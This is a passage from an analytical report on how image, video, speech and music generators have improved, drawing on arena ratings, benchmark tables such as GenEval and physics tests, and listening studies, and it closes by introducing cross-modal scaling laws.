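There is even less evidence for robotics. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, a different model from the same company, had a software horizon of nearly five hours, more than 100 times as long. This gap in ability fits LeCun's argument that skill with language doesn't carry over easily to the physical world, but a single robotics estimate can't show whether robots are improving more slowly than programming agents or started later and are now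 keeping pace.

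## The record of image generation

Time horizons don't suit pictures, so the longest record of progress in image generation comes from people's votes. In a table from 29 September 2026, Artificial Analysis rates 165 image generators on one scale, from DALL-E 2 and other models of 2022 to models that came out that month. These are the models that set a new record when they appeared, apart from two that beat the old one by five points or less:

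| Released | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | 542 |
| December 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stability AI | 548 |
| July 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | Stability AI | 677 |
| September 2023 | DALL-E 3 | OpenAI | 776 |
| December 2023 | Midjourney v6 | Midjourney | 874 |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 [pro] | Black Forest Labs | 890 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (v002) | Google | 915 |
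| April 2025 | GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | 1010 |
| September 2025 | Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 1028 |
| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | Google | 1100 |
| February 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1124 |
| April 2026 | GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 1171 |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1195 |

The record rose by 332 points in the 15 months to December 2023 (about 22 a month), by 41 in the next 12 months (about 3 a month) and by 280 in the 21 months after that (about 13 a month). With these gaps, voters should prefer Midjourney v6 to DALL-E 2 about 87% of the time, Imagen 3 to Midjourney v6 only 56% of the time, and GPT Image 2.5 to Imagen 3 83% of the time. The margins of error for Midjourney v6 and Imagen 3 are 8 and 9 points, so chance in the voting can't explain the slow year.

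This looks like one S-curve followed by another, but the pattern depends on where we divide the record. The gains in each 12-month period are:

| Year | Gain in the 12 months to September | Gain in the 12 months to December |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 234 | 326 |
| 2024 | 114 | 41 |
| 2025 | 138 | 190 |
| 2026 | 167 | – |

The December column shows a plateau in 2024, while the September column shows a fast first year followed by three years of slightly rising gains. The difference comes mostly from Midjourney v6, which arrived just before the end of 2023. A straight line from the first record to the last passes only 6 points below the December 2024 record, so the slow growth in 2024 may have been a return to trend after an unusually fast 2023.

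The dates are uncertain too. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, five months before the date in the table. If the first phase is counted from the announcement, it lasted 20 months and averaged about 17 points a month, not far above the pace since 2024.

A sum of two logistic curves, in the form Jin and colleagues use, has seven adjustable numbers. That is a lot for 15 records, so the sum would probably fit well even if progress had not followed two S-curves. The second rise was also uneven, with gains of 95 points in the four months to April 2025, 18 in the next five months and 72 in the two after that. This pattern is closer to the jumps and waits that Sood and Tellis found in older technologies than to a smooth curve.

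### How diffusion models draw

Midjourney has published little about its models, but the other record-holders up to the end of 2024 were all diffusion models or close relatives. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each picture with random noise:

noisy picture = √s × picture + √(1 - s) × noise

The picture is almost clean when s is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when s is close to 0. The network takes the noisy picture, the value of s and a caption, and predicts the noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, typically in 20 to 50 steps.

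The prompt influences every step. In a common method called guidance, the network guesses the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program combines the two:

guess = without + g × (with - without)

If g is 1, the result is the guess made with the prompt. Users of Stable Diffusion often set g at about 7, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Stable Diffusion reduces computation by working on a compressed version of the picture. A 512 by 512 pixel picture takes about 786,000 numbers to describe, and the compressed version takes about 16,000.

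Better training data produced part of the first rise. Betker and colleagues at OpenAI explain in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023) that internet captions often leave out most of what is in a picture. For DALL-E 3, they had a model write detailed captions and used these for 95% of the training examples.

In 2024 Stability AI and Black Forest Labs replaced the older kind of network inside their models with a transformer, the design behind language models. Stability AI's score rose by 161 points between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Large, but the record hardly moved. Most of the year's progress was other companies catching up with Midjourney, whose next two versions scored 847 and 878. The record can therefore stay flat while a technique improves most of the field.

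Diffusion models had trouble following some instructions about number, spelling and position. They refine the whole picture at once, and nothing in the process requires the number of apples to be fixed at seven before apples start to appear. Early versions also encoded the prompt with a small text model that captured its general subject but often lost the spelling of words or which object belonged on the left.

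### Generators built on language models

OpenAI added a different kind of image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*, OpenAI offered the same technology to developers in April under the name GPT Image 1. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-4o system card describes the generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model produces text. Because the generator is part of a language model, it can use what the model has learned about spelling, objects and instructions.

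Google's designs seem to divide image generation between two models. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* describes a transformer based on the language model Gemini 3 Flash, together with a rendering model whose design Google hasn't disclosed. Users can choose between two levels of reasoning. The language model may determine the layout, and the rendering model, which could use diffusion, may then produce the image.

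The most detailed accounts of GPT Image 2 are second-hand. Duke University attributes the model's improvement to "reasoning before rendering". The Human2AI's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with text generation and thinking* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that the model can search the web, make several candidate pictures and check the result against the prompt. It also presents the 2026 launch as OpenAI's move away from diffusion, but OpenAI's own document dates that move to 2025.

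A model can raise its score substantially by making several pictures and choosing the best, even if it gets no better at drawing. If a model drew four pictures and always picked the one voters would like best, that picture would beat a fifth by the same model 80% of the time, which is worth about 240 points. Real models choose less well, so the gain would be smaller. But some of the second rise may come from companies using more computing power for each picture, as they do when language models reason.

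### Did the new design cause the second rise?

The timing suggests that it did. GPT Image 1 beat the old record by 95 points, after the record had risen by 41 points over the previous year. In November 2025 Nano Banana Pro, which Google built on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 73 points more than FLUX.2 [flex], the best model Black Forest Labs released that month.

But diffusion models improved quickly in 2025 too. Google's Imagen 4 Ultra, a diffusion model, came within 13 points of GPT Image 1 two months later. In September ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, which uses a diffusion transformer, scored 18 points more than GPT Image 1. Diffusion models had gained 113 points in nine months, almost three times as much as in the whole of 2024. The distinction between the designs isn't clean, because companies could add much of a language model's knowledge without abandoning diffusion. ByteDance used a model that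 processes text and images to rewrite users' prompts, and Black Forest Labs joined FLUX.2 to a language model from Mistral.

Using a language model isn't enough by itself to produce good images, either. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, from January 2025, generates images autoregressively, and its score of 532 is 10 points below DALL-E 2's. HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released*, which covers both diffusion models and language models that generate images, also reports that Janus-Pro underperformed.

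The fairest comparison would be between two versions of one model that differ only in whether they plan. Artificial Analysis has something close to this for NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image. The standard version scored 986, and an "agentic" version, which presumably plans or revises its work, scored 993. The 7-point difference is within the margin of error. Planning may help other models more, particularly if their developers trained them to use it.

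The release dates also make it harder to connect technique with progress. OpenAI showed pictures drawn by GPT-4o in May 2024, in the middle of the slow year, but didn't release that ability for another ten months. If OpenAI had released it at once, the record might not have a plateau. Language models probably contributed a good deal to the second rise, but the ratings don't separate their contribution from those of better data, larger models and more computing per picture.

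### The older automatic measure

Before arenas, researchers compared generators with a formula, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. A program takes thousands of real pictures and thousands of generated ones, and passes them through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers that describe its features. The program then compares the averages of the two sets (m₁ and m₂) and how their features vary together (the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂):

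FID = |m₁ - m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ - 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. If real pictures have an average of 10 and a spread of 2, and generated ones have an average of 11 and a spread of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID is better, and two sets with identical statistics score zero.

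FID was useful while many generated pictures were visibly distorted. On captions from the COCO collection of photographs, the best published scores fell from 12.2 for OpenAI's GLIDE in December 2021 to 7.3 for Google's Imagen in May 2022. The measure became less informative as pictures improved, because it compares whole collections without measuring whether each picture matches its prompt. Shuffling a generator's pictures among the prompts would leave its FID unchanged. FID also relies on features from Inception, which was trained to recognise objects, so it reveals little about whether a sign is spelled correctly.

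In 2023, Podell and colleagues found that SDXL, the image model they had built, had a worse FID score than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, even though people preferred its pictures. Based on the arena ratings, SDXL should win 78% of votes against version 1.5 and 68% against version 2.1.

Artificial Analysis gave the same reason for starting its arena in 2024: human preferences had replaced objective measures as models became more accurate. Using an AI model as the judge didn't work well at the time. *GenAI Arena* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's quality scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with human votes, and that its other scores were no better than guesses.

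### When two arenas disagree

Arenas have their own problems, which are clearest when two of them rate the same models. In April 2026 Arena (2026) gave GPT Image 2 a score of 1512, 242 points above Nano Banana 2 with web search. That lead was about five times its lead in Artificial Analysis' September table.

The passage of time explains some of this. GPT Image 2's score on Arena had fallen to 1383 by October, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Nano Banana 2 was no longer in the top ten, where the lowest score was 1269, so if it was still listed, the gap was at least 114. Other gaps between leading models also differ:

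| Gap | Arena, October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst over GPT Image 2 | 42 | 24 |
| GPT Image 2 over Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT Image 2 over Meta's Muse Image | 109 | 59 |
| GPT Image 2 over Seedream 5.0 Pro | 128 | 92 |
| GPT Image 2 over Nano Banana 2 | at least 114 | 47 |

The two arenas rank these models in nearly the same order, though Muse Image was ahead of Nano Banana 2 on Arena and is behind it on Artificial Analysis. The gaps between models are consistently wider on Arena. A stretched scale alone doesn't explain this, because earlier models show no such difference. In February, OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) listed FLUX.2 [max] 79 points behind GPT Image 1.5 on Arena, and Artificial Analysis has them 84 apart.

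The arenas differ in their voters, prompts and settings. Arena's prompts come from its users, and Arena found that about 43% of these prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic pictures. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a set of prompts spread evenly over ten kinds of use, such as advertising and architecture, and nine abilities, such as lettering and anatomy. The company screens its voters and gives them hints about what to look for. Arena tested GPT Image 2 at medium quality, while Artificial Analysis tested it at high quality. None of these differences obviously explains why the gaps are smaller at Artificial Analysis.

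Bad prompts also shrink the measured gap between models. Arena removed about 15% of its prompts as noise, including requests for a written CV and for a video, and found that strong models rose and weak ones fell. If a model wins 80% of votes on sensible prompts and 50% on the other 15%, for example, it wins 75.5% overall, and its lead shrinks from 241 points to 196. An arena can therefore make the leaders look further ahead just by cleaning its data.

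This uncertainty affects the apparent shape of the frontier. The top score on Arena, formerly LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), rose 248 points, from 1264 in mid-December to 1512 in April. The record on Artificial Analysis' scale rose only 66 points over the same months. A chart of Arena scores would therefore show a sudden leap in spring 2026, where a chart of Artificial Analysis scores would show an ordinary step.

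### Old pictures, new voters

Models released four years apart are hard to compare even within a single arena. Voters now judge DALL-E 2 on prompts that Artificial Analysis wrote for current models, including requests for diagrams and long passages of text that nobody expected a generator to manage in 2022. This probably makes the early models look worse, and the first rise look steeper, than they would have to voters in 2022.

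People's tastes could also have changed, but one check suggests this hasn't mattered much. In 2024, *Image Generators in the Arena* listed Midjourney v6 just ahead of Stable Diffusion 3, with DALL-E 3 HD and Playground v2.5 well behind. The September 2026 table has the same order, except that the last two are nearly tied.

Newer models' scores have been less stable. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis had HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 level with GPT Image 1.5 at 1265 points. By September, on the new scale with screened voters, HiDream's model was 85 points behind. Scores also depend on how a company runs the model. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 appears twice in the September table, at 985 on Tencent's own cloud service and 944 elsewhere, a 41-point gap as large as the record's entire gain in 2024.

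HunyuanImage 3.0's ranking also depended on the arena. Ming Pao's *騰訊混元圖像3.0 全球「盲測」居首* (2025) reported that it ranked first of 26 models on LMArena in October 2025. In Artificial Analysis' table, neither version would have set a record, since Seedream 4.0 and GPT Image 1 were already ahead.

The table has no generators from before 2022, so it can't show whether progress started slowly, as it would on an S-curve. Its latest Midjourney entry is an early version of v7 from April 2025. Older models may also disappear, because Artificial Analysis drops those it no longer maintains. Corsummit (2026) reported that OpenAI would withdraw DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026. If it did, those models can't generate images for the prompts that Artificial Analysis adds each month, so their scores must come from older prompts.

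Scores from the old and new scales are also easy to mix up. In autumn 2026, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) still gave GPT Image 2's June score of 1,339 on the old scale, which makes the newer GPT Image 2.5, at 1,195 on the new scale, look much worse.

The ratings are good evidence that image generation improved greatly after 2022 and again after 2024. They are weaker evidence of the exact pace, and especially weak evidence of whether progress has levelled off. Each month, Artificial Analysis retires prompts on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. If every good model can draw a convincing portrait, it replaces prompts for such portraits with harder ones, so the ratings can keep rising after ordinary pictures have stopped improving.

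### Realism, counting and layout

For simple scenes, realism is close to its ceiling. In a 2025 Microsoft study, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, about 12,500 people judged whether pictures were real or generated. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. Once viewers can't tell a generated landscape from a photograph, making it more realistic won't win it more votes.

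Following exact instructions has taken longer. GenEval, a test from 2023, uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. Researchers at DeepSeek and at Alibaba's Qwen team published these results in 2025, shown here beside the arena scores:

| Model | One object | Counting | Position | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 97% | 35% | 4% | 455 |
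| DALL-E 2 | 94% | 49% | 10% | 542 |
| SDXL | 98% | 39% | 15% | 677 |
| DALL-E 3 | 96% | 47% | 43% | 776 |
| Janus-Pro | 99% | 59% | 79% | 532 |
| GPT Image 1 | 99% | 85% | 75% | 1010 |

The models of 2022 could already draw a single object on request, so scores on that task have stayed flat. Counting accuracy hardly improved during the first rise in arena scores, then nearly doubled between DALL-E 3 and GPT Image 1, though the test asks for no more than four objects. Models went from almost never placing one object to the left of another correctly to doing so about three times in four. A single arena score combines abilities that improved at different times, some of which had levelled off before the record began.

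Janus-Pro follows instructions about position better than GPT Image 1, but voters almost always prefer GPT Image 1. Janus-Pro's pictures are small and less attractive, so here the language-model design improved how well the pictures matched the prompt but not how good they looked. This supports the idea that language models caused the part of the second rise that came from following prompts better.

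Kamath and colleagues (2025) found in *GenEval 2* that the original GenEval's automatic scores for recent models differed from human judgments by up to 17.7 percentage points, which they take as a sign that the test had been saturated for some time. Small differences between recent models' GenEval scores therefore mean little.

Image models have become better at rendering text quickly but unevenly. On a test of long passages, the Qwen team measured GPT Image 1's accuracy at 96% in English and 62% in Chinese. FLUX.1 [dev], a diffusion model from 2024, scored 61% in English and less than 1% in Chinese. Accuracy on long English text may therefore be close to the test's maximum, while accuracy on Chinese text had more room to improve.

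Image models were still making large gains in lettering and layout in 2026. ShiZhen AI's *GPT-Image-2 Dominates Image Generation* puts GPT Image 2's lead in April at 316 points for text, 247 for photorealism and 197 for art. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 91 points for text over the previous version, compared with 79 overall. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions more accurate infographics and better layout in the September release.

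Since then the record has paused again. In late November, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) still ranked GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first on Arena with 1430 points, ahead of its successor, GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, with 1414. Arena ran the successor at medium quality, which may have lowered its score. The record also paused for much longer in 2024, before rising by 95 points at once.

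## The record of video, speech and music generation

Ratings of video generators go back only to late 2024. In September 2026 the text-to-video board at Arena rated 48 generators on one scale, and these set records when they came out:

| Released | Model | Developer | Sound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Mochi 1 | Genmo | No | 1006 |
| December 2024 | Sora | OpenAI | No | 1069 |
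| December 2024 | Veo 2 | Google | No | 1164 |
| May 2025 | Veo 3, silent version | Google | No | 1253 |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 | Google | Yes | 1340 |
| September 2025 | Sora 2 Pro | OpenAI | Yes | 1367 |
| March 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | Yes | 1479 |
| May 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash | Google | Yes | 1511 |
| August 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Google | Yes | 1515 |

With these gaps, the newest model should win about 95% of votes against Mochi 1. Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025) reports that Sora held the record for only a week before Google announced Veo 2, though almost nobody outside Google could work out how to try Veo 2.

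The record text-to-video score rose by 361 points in the 11 months to September 2025 and then stalled. The top score on LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) was 1383 in mid-December. Arena (2026) ranked Google's Veo 3.1 first with 1381 on 6 March, but by 12 May it ranked ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 first with 1457. Seedance 2.0's score has since risen to 1479.

Veo 3.1 is missing from the table because its score had settled at about 1364 by September, just below Sora 2 Pro's. First scores often come down like this. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* reports that Gemini Omni Flash led with 1527 points around its launch, but Agentpedia (2026) notes that this score was based on only 2,649 votes. After about 22,000 votes, its score was 1511. The newer version's 4-point lead is based on 1,777 votes, so it means very little.

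During the stall, Arena also changed who could vote. People used to vote on the chat service Discord, where anyone could judge clips that others had requested. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that since March only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. Sora 2 Pro's score suggests that this change did not produce the jump that spring. The model scored 1367 in both March and September, although it received more than 31,000 further votes in between.

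### Did video follow images?

Both records rose quickly, stalled and then jumped. If video were following the same curve as images a fixed time later, as Becker's assumption implies, each phase would arrive after the same delay. The delay has shrunk instead:

| Phase | Images | Video | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest record on the board | September 2022 | October 2024 | 25 months |
| Last record before the slow phase | December 2023 | September 2025 | 21 months |
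| Next large jump | April 2025 | March 2026 | 11 months |

The first row is the weakest, because Mochi 1 was not the first video generator. Runway's Gen-2, which made silent clips of about four seconds, was available to the public from mid-2023. If we count from Gen-2, video started about nine months after images, fell 21 months behind, and then narrowed the gap to 11 months. Neither starting date fits well with a constant delay. But each record has only one slow phase, and technologies that improve in irregular jumps could easily produce this pattern by chance.

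People noticed the slow phase at the time. A month after Sora 2 came out, the venture capital firm a16z wrote of "a sense that progress might be slowing" in *There Is No God Tier Video Model But There Is Something Better*. The firm had a reason to welcome a slowdown, since it also argued that a market without one dominant model leaves more room for start-ups. A ceiling estimated at that point would have proved more than 100 points too low within about five months.

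### What sound did to the ratings

Veo 3 could generate speech, sound effects and music along with the picture. Arena rated it with and without sound, so we can separate the improvement in video from the effect of adding sound. The silent version scored 89 points above Veo 2, and sound added another 87. OpenEnvision Lab lists a 99-point difference in February 2026 between the silent and audible versions of the cheaper Veo 3 Fast. So about half of the biggest advance of 2025 came from a second modality, though a chart of the record would show it all as better video.

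Ratings of video without sound show a longer slow phase. Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces Artificial Analysis' scores from April, which appear to come from its board without sound. Veo 3, from May 2025, had 1221 points, and Kling 3.0, which the Chinese company Kuaishou released in February 2026, had 1241. The 20-point gap implies that Kling 3.0, released nine months later, would win 53% of votes against Veo 3. Sora 2 Pro had 1196, so without sound it was no advance on Veo 3, although it set a record at Arena.

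The top score for silent video then jumped as well. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* also listed the leading scores without sound, which were 1357 for Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, 1273 for Seedance 2.0 and 1250 for Kling 3.0. HappyHorse came out two months after Kling 3.0 and, at these scores, should beat it 65% of the time.

With sound, HappyHorse and Seedance tied at 1211, so Seedance's audio made up for its entire 84-point deficit in pictures. Seedance generates sound and picture together in one system, which *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes as a change from ByteDance's earlier method of producing them in parallel streams. ByteDance hasn't published the design in detail, so we can't tell how much of the improvement this change caused.

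### Length, consistency and cost

A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 pictures that must be consistent with one another. If a woman walks behind a pillar, she should come out the other side in the same coat. Generating each frame separately would make details flicker, so most leading models whose designs are public remove noise from a whole stretch of video at once. OpenAI described this approach for Sora in early 2024. Sora compresses the clip, cuts it into small blocks that each cover a patch of the picture over a few moments, and uses a transformer to compare every block with every other.

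Doubling a clip's length doubles the number of blocks and roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between them, so longer clips need disproportionately more computing power. A developer can save computing power by generating a short piece and then continuing from its end, but small errors carry over into the next piece and accumulate. According to *Generative Video Takes Off*, Sora could take 10 to 20 minutes to render a clip as short as three seconds, and models that handled only a few frames at a time struggled to keep characters and scenery consistent.

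The maximum length of generated video clips has hardly increased in nearly two years, while video models' ratings have risen by hundreds of points. Sora made up to 20 seconds of video when OpenAI released it in December 2024. Seedance 2.0 makes 4 to 15 seconds, and MiniMax's H3, from July 2026, also stops at 15 (Willison, 2026). Agentpedia lists a limit of 10 seconds for Gemini Omni Flash and 25 for Sora 2 Pro. Companies may see little demand for longer takes, since most shots in films last only a few seconds. Seedance can put several shots into one clip, which is closer to what an editor needs, though ByteDance admits that the model still has trouble keeping several characters consistent.

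Prices have fallen much more clearly. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed Veo 3.1 at $24 per minute of video and Gemini Omni Flash at $6. Arena's voters would prefer Gemini Omni Flash about 70% of the time. Video still costs much more than pictures. Ten seconds from Gemini Omni Flash cost a dollar, and at the price Agentpedia gives, a dollar would buy about 29 pictures from Google's cheapest recent image model. A developer can therefore afford far fewer attempts per finished video than per finished picture, in training or in use.

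### Videos that look right and move wrong

IEEE Spectrum gives baseball as an example of what goes wrong in generated video. The catcher may throw the pitch, or the ball may leave before the pitcher moves. Every frame could pass for a photograph, but the order of events is wrong.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues tested video models' understanding of physics in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 scenes, such as a ball rolling into an object or paint spreading in water, twice each from three angles. Each model was given the start of a scene and generated the next five seconds. The researchers compared where, when and how much things moved in the real and generated versions. A score of 100% meant that the generated video was as close to the real one as a second real take was.

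None of the eight models scored above 30%. Sora scored lowest, at 10%, yet its videos looked the most real. An AI judge shown a real clip and a Sora clip identified the generated one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the models, how real the videos looked was unrelated to how correctly things moved in them.

Scores on this test could still rise quickly. By April 2025 the Chinese company Sand AI had reported 56% for its MAGI-1 model when given several seconds of real video to continue, compared with 29.5% for the best earlier model under the same conditions. From a single starting frame, MAGI-1 scored only 30%. Much of its advantage therefore came from making better use of the movement in the video it was given, and a model working from a written prompt has no such video.

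*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) tests videos made from prompts. A program turns each prompt into questions about the objects, actions and physics that the video should show, and an AI model answers them from the video.

| Model | Objects | Actions | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Veo 3 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

On these prompts, models nearly always put the right things in the picture, but they still lose about three in ten points for physics. The physics scores are also the least reliable. Their correlation with people's ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.68 for actions, and it rose only to 0.57 when people rather than an AI model answered the questions. Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about whether a splash looks right.

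*PVBench* (2026), a larger test from October, covers about 7,200 videos from 12 model configurations and measures how individual objects move. It checks its automatic scoring against a human study that averages ratings from ten trained people for each video.

A clip can look real even when its objects move wrongly, so viewers' preferences could level off while physical accuracy still has far to go. If two clips look equally real, a voter who doesn't notice that a glass falls too slowly in one has no reason to prefer the more accurate one. Developers who train their models on such votes would have little reason to correct the motion.

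So far, though, the models voters prefer haven't been bad at physics. *RigidBench* (2026) gave eight models a starting picture and compared the paths of solid objects in their videos with a reference. The two versions of Seedance 2.0 followed the reference paths most closely, and Seedance 2.0 also led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for image-to-video with sound in August. The faster version beat each of the other companies' models on at least 65% of the examples. Yet both versions came last on a standard measure of how similar the frames look, even though the faster one had the steadiest background of all eight models.

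These tests use different scenes, models and scoring, and none covers the whole period from Mochi 1 to Gemini Omni Flash. We have a record of viewers' preferences since 2024, but no comparable record of how accurately objects move in generated videos.

### Speech

Speech synthesis has a much longer record of measurements, but on the easiest material there is almost no difference left to measure between synthetic and human speech. Listeners usually rate how natural a recording sounds from 1 to 5. Averages from different experiments aren't comparable, because listeners and recordings differ, so the useful figure is the gap between the ratings of synthetic and human speech within one experiment.

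In 2016 van den Oord and colleagues at DeepMind introduced WaveNet, a neural network that generates a sound wave one point at a time, with 16,000 points for each second of audio, predicting each point from those before it. Listeners rated its American English 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.55 for recordings of a person and 3.86 for the best older system, which joined snippets of recorded speech. WaveNet had closed about half of the gap between that system and human speech. A year later Shen and colleagues at Google combined a version of WaveNet with a network that worked out the rhythm and melody of a sentence from its text. Their system, Tacotron 2, scored 4.53, compared with 4.58 for professional recordings.

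Direct comparisons are a stricter test. When listeners heard Tacotron 2 and the human speaker back to back, they still slightly preferred the human, by 0.27 on a scale from -3 to 3. In *NaturalSpeech* (2022), Tan and colleagues reduced that difference to 0.01, too small to distinguish from chance. In *StyleTTS 2* (2023), Li and colleagues found that listeners even preferred synthetic speech to the original recordings. They suspected this was because single sentences cut from an audiobook sound odd out of context. On recordings that had never been part of a story, their system and the human speakers scored about the same.

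These results are for short, clean passages read in voices the system was trained on. Copying a stranger's voice from a sample is harder, but listeners now struggle to detect those copies too. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

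In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) compared clones of real people's voices with generic synthetic voices that didn't copy anyone. Listeners judged 58% of the clones to be human, close to the 62% for real recordings, but only 41% of the generic voices. Listeners who know that some voices are fake start to doubt the real ones, so their difficulty in telling clones from real recordings partly reflects this suspicion.

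None of this covers a long conversation, an argument or a joke that depends on timing. Those have no series of measurements comparable to the one for reading aloud, and the public arenas for synthetic speech opened only in 2024.

The timing of progress in speech does not fit easily with a single curve, because synthetic reading scored within 0.05 points of a human voice in 2017, before OpenAI had released its first GPT model. A supporter of the single curve could reply that reading aloud is an easy task, which a general trend would pass early, just as models passed easy language tests early. That reply works, but it explains the timing by the difficulty of the task, which leaves little for the modality to explain. The remaining flaws in synthetic speech may also shrink as language models improve, because where to pause or which word to stress often depends on what a sentence means.

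### Music

There is no long series of measurements for music. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), Grötschla and colleagues ranked 12 generators using about 15,000 comparisons from 2,500 people. They believed this was the first ranking of the leading models by listeners' preferences. A single study can't show a rate of progress.

We have facts about the products instead. OpenAI's Jukebox, from April 2020, could produce songs with recognisable singing, but it needed about nine hours to make one minute of audio, and OpenAI acknowledged that its songs lacked larger structures such as repeated choruses. In March 2024 the American company Suno offered complete two-minute songs, and by May 2025 its limit was eight minutes. Unlike video clips, songs became long enough for ordinary use within a few years. However, length is a poor measure of quality,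 and Suno publishes few details of its methods.

Listening tests suggest that casual listeners often can't identify generated songs. In the best-known test, run in 2025 for the French streaming service Deezer, the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries. Deezer reported that 97% failed to tell which tracks AI had made. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because passing apparently required getting all three right, and 87.5% of people would fail by guessing. A result worse than guessing implies that listeners leaned towards one answer, probably that the songs were human. Deezer also promotes its own tool for detecting AI music, so it benefits from the finding that people struggle to detect it themselves.

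*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) is a better test because it controls which songs people compare. Each listener heard one human song and one made by a Suno user, and had to pick the generated one. Listeners did little better than chance when the songs were paired at random, but were right about two-thirds of the time when the songs were similar in style. A difference in genre, such as between a folk ballad and a dance track, makes it harder to notice differences in the voice and the recording, which were the clues listeners mentioned most.

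### The modalities side by side

Each date below is a judgment about when the public could first use a system for ordinary purposes. The speech dates are for natural-sounding voices, since robotic but intelligible ones are decades older. The rates are in different units, so a larger number in one row doesn't mean faster progress than in another.

| Modality | First usable systems | Recent rate | Part that looks near a ceiling | Quality of the evidence |
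|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code | 2020–2022 | Time horizon on software tasks doubled about every 4 months in 2025 and early 2026 | Older question-and-answer tests | Good where answers can be checked, poor for writing |
| Images | 2022 | About 13 arena points a month since December 2024 | Realism of simple scenes | Four years on one scale, but it measures preference |
| Video | 2023 | 148 arena points in the 11 months to August 2026, most of them in one jump | Showing the requested objects | Less than two years, with sound and picture mixed; no long series for physics |
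| Speech | 2016–2017 | Too little room left to measure in short read passages | Naturalness of short, clear passages | Good comparisons with human recordings, but little on conversation |
| Music | 2023–2024 | Unknown | Possibly passing as human to casual listeners | A few listening tests and no long series |

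## Whether the modalities share causes: scaling laws and transfer

Image, video, speech and music generators improved at different times, but their progress may have some of the same causes. Product ratings don't separate these causes, but researchers can by training a family of models and changing one thing at a time. The results usually fit a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data or computing power grows.

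### One formula for several kinds of data

In an early comparison across modalities, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on about 100 million downscaled web images, 100 hours of video, captioned images, and computer-generated mathematics problems (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, 2020). They compared the results with existing ones for text. Every model was trained to predict the next piece of data, whether that was part of a word, a colour value or a digit.

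Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. It is the average of -log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of data that came next. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin. The best possible model gives heads and tails 50% each, and its loss is 0.69. A model that always gives heads 70% has a loss of 0.78. Training can't reduce the loss below 0.69, so that part is called the irreducible loss. The other 0.09 is reducible, because it comes from the model's wrong probabilities.

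For each kind of data, the loss followed the same formula:

L = L_inf + (x0 / x)^a

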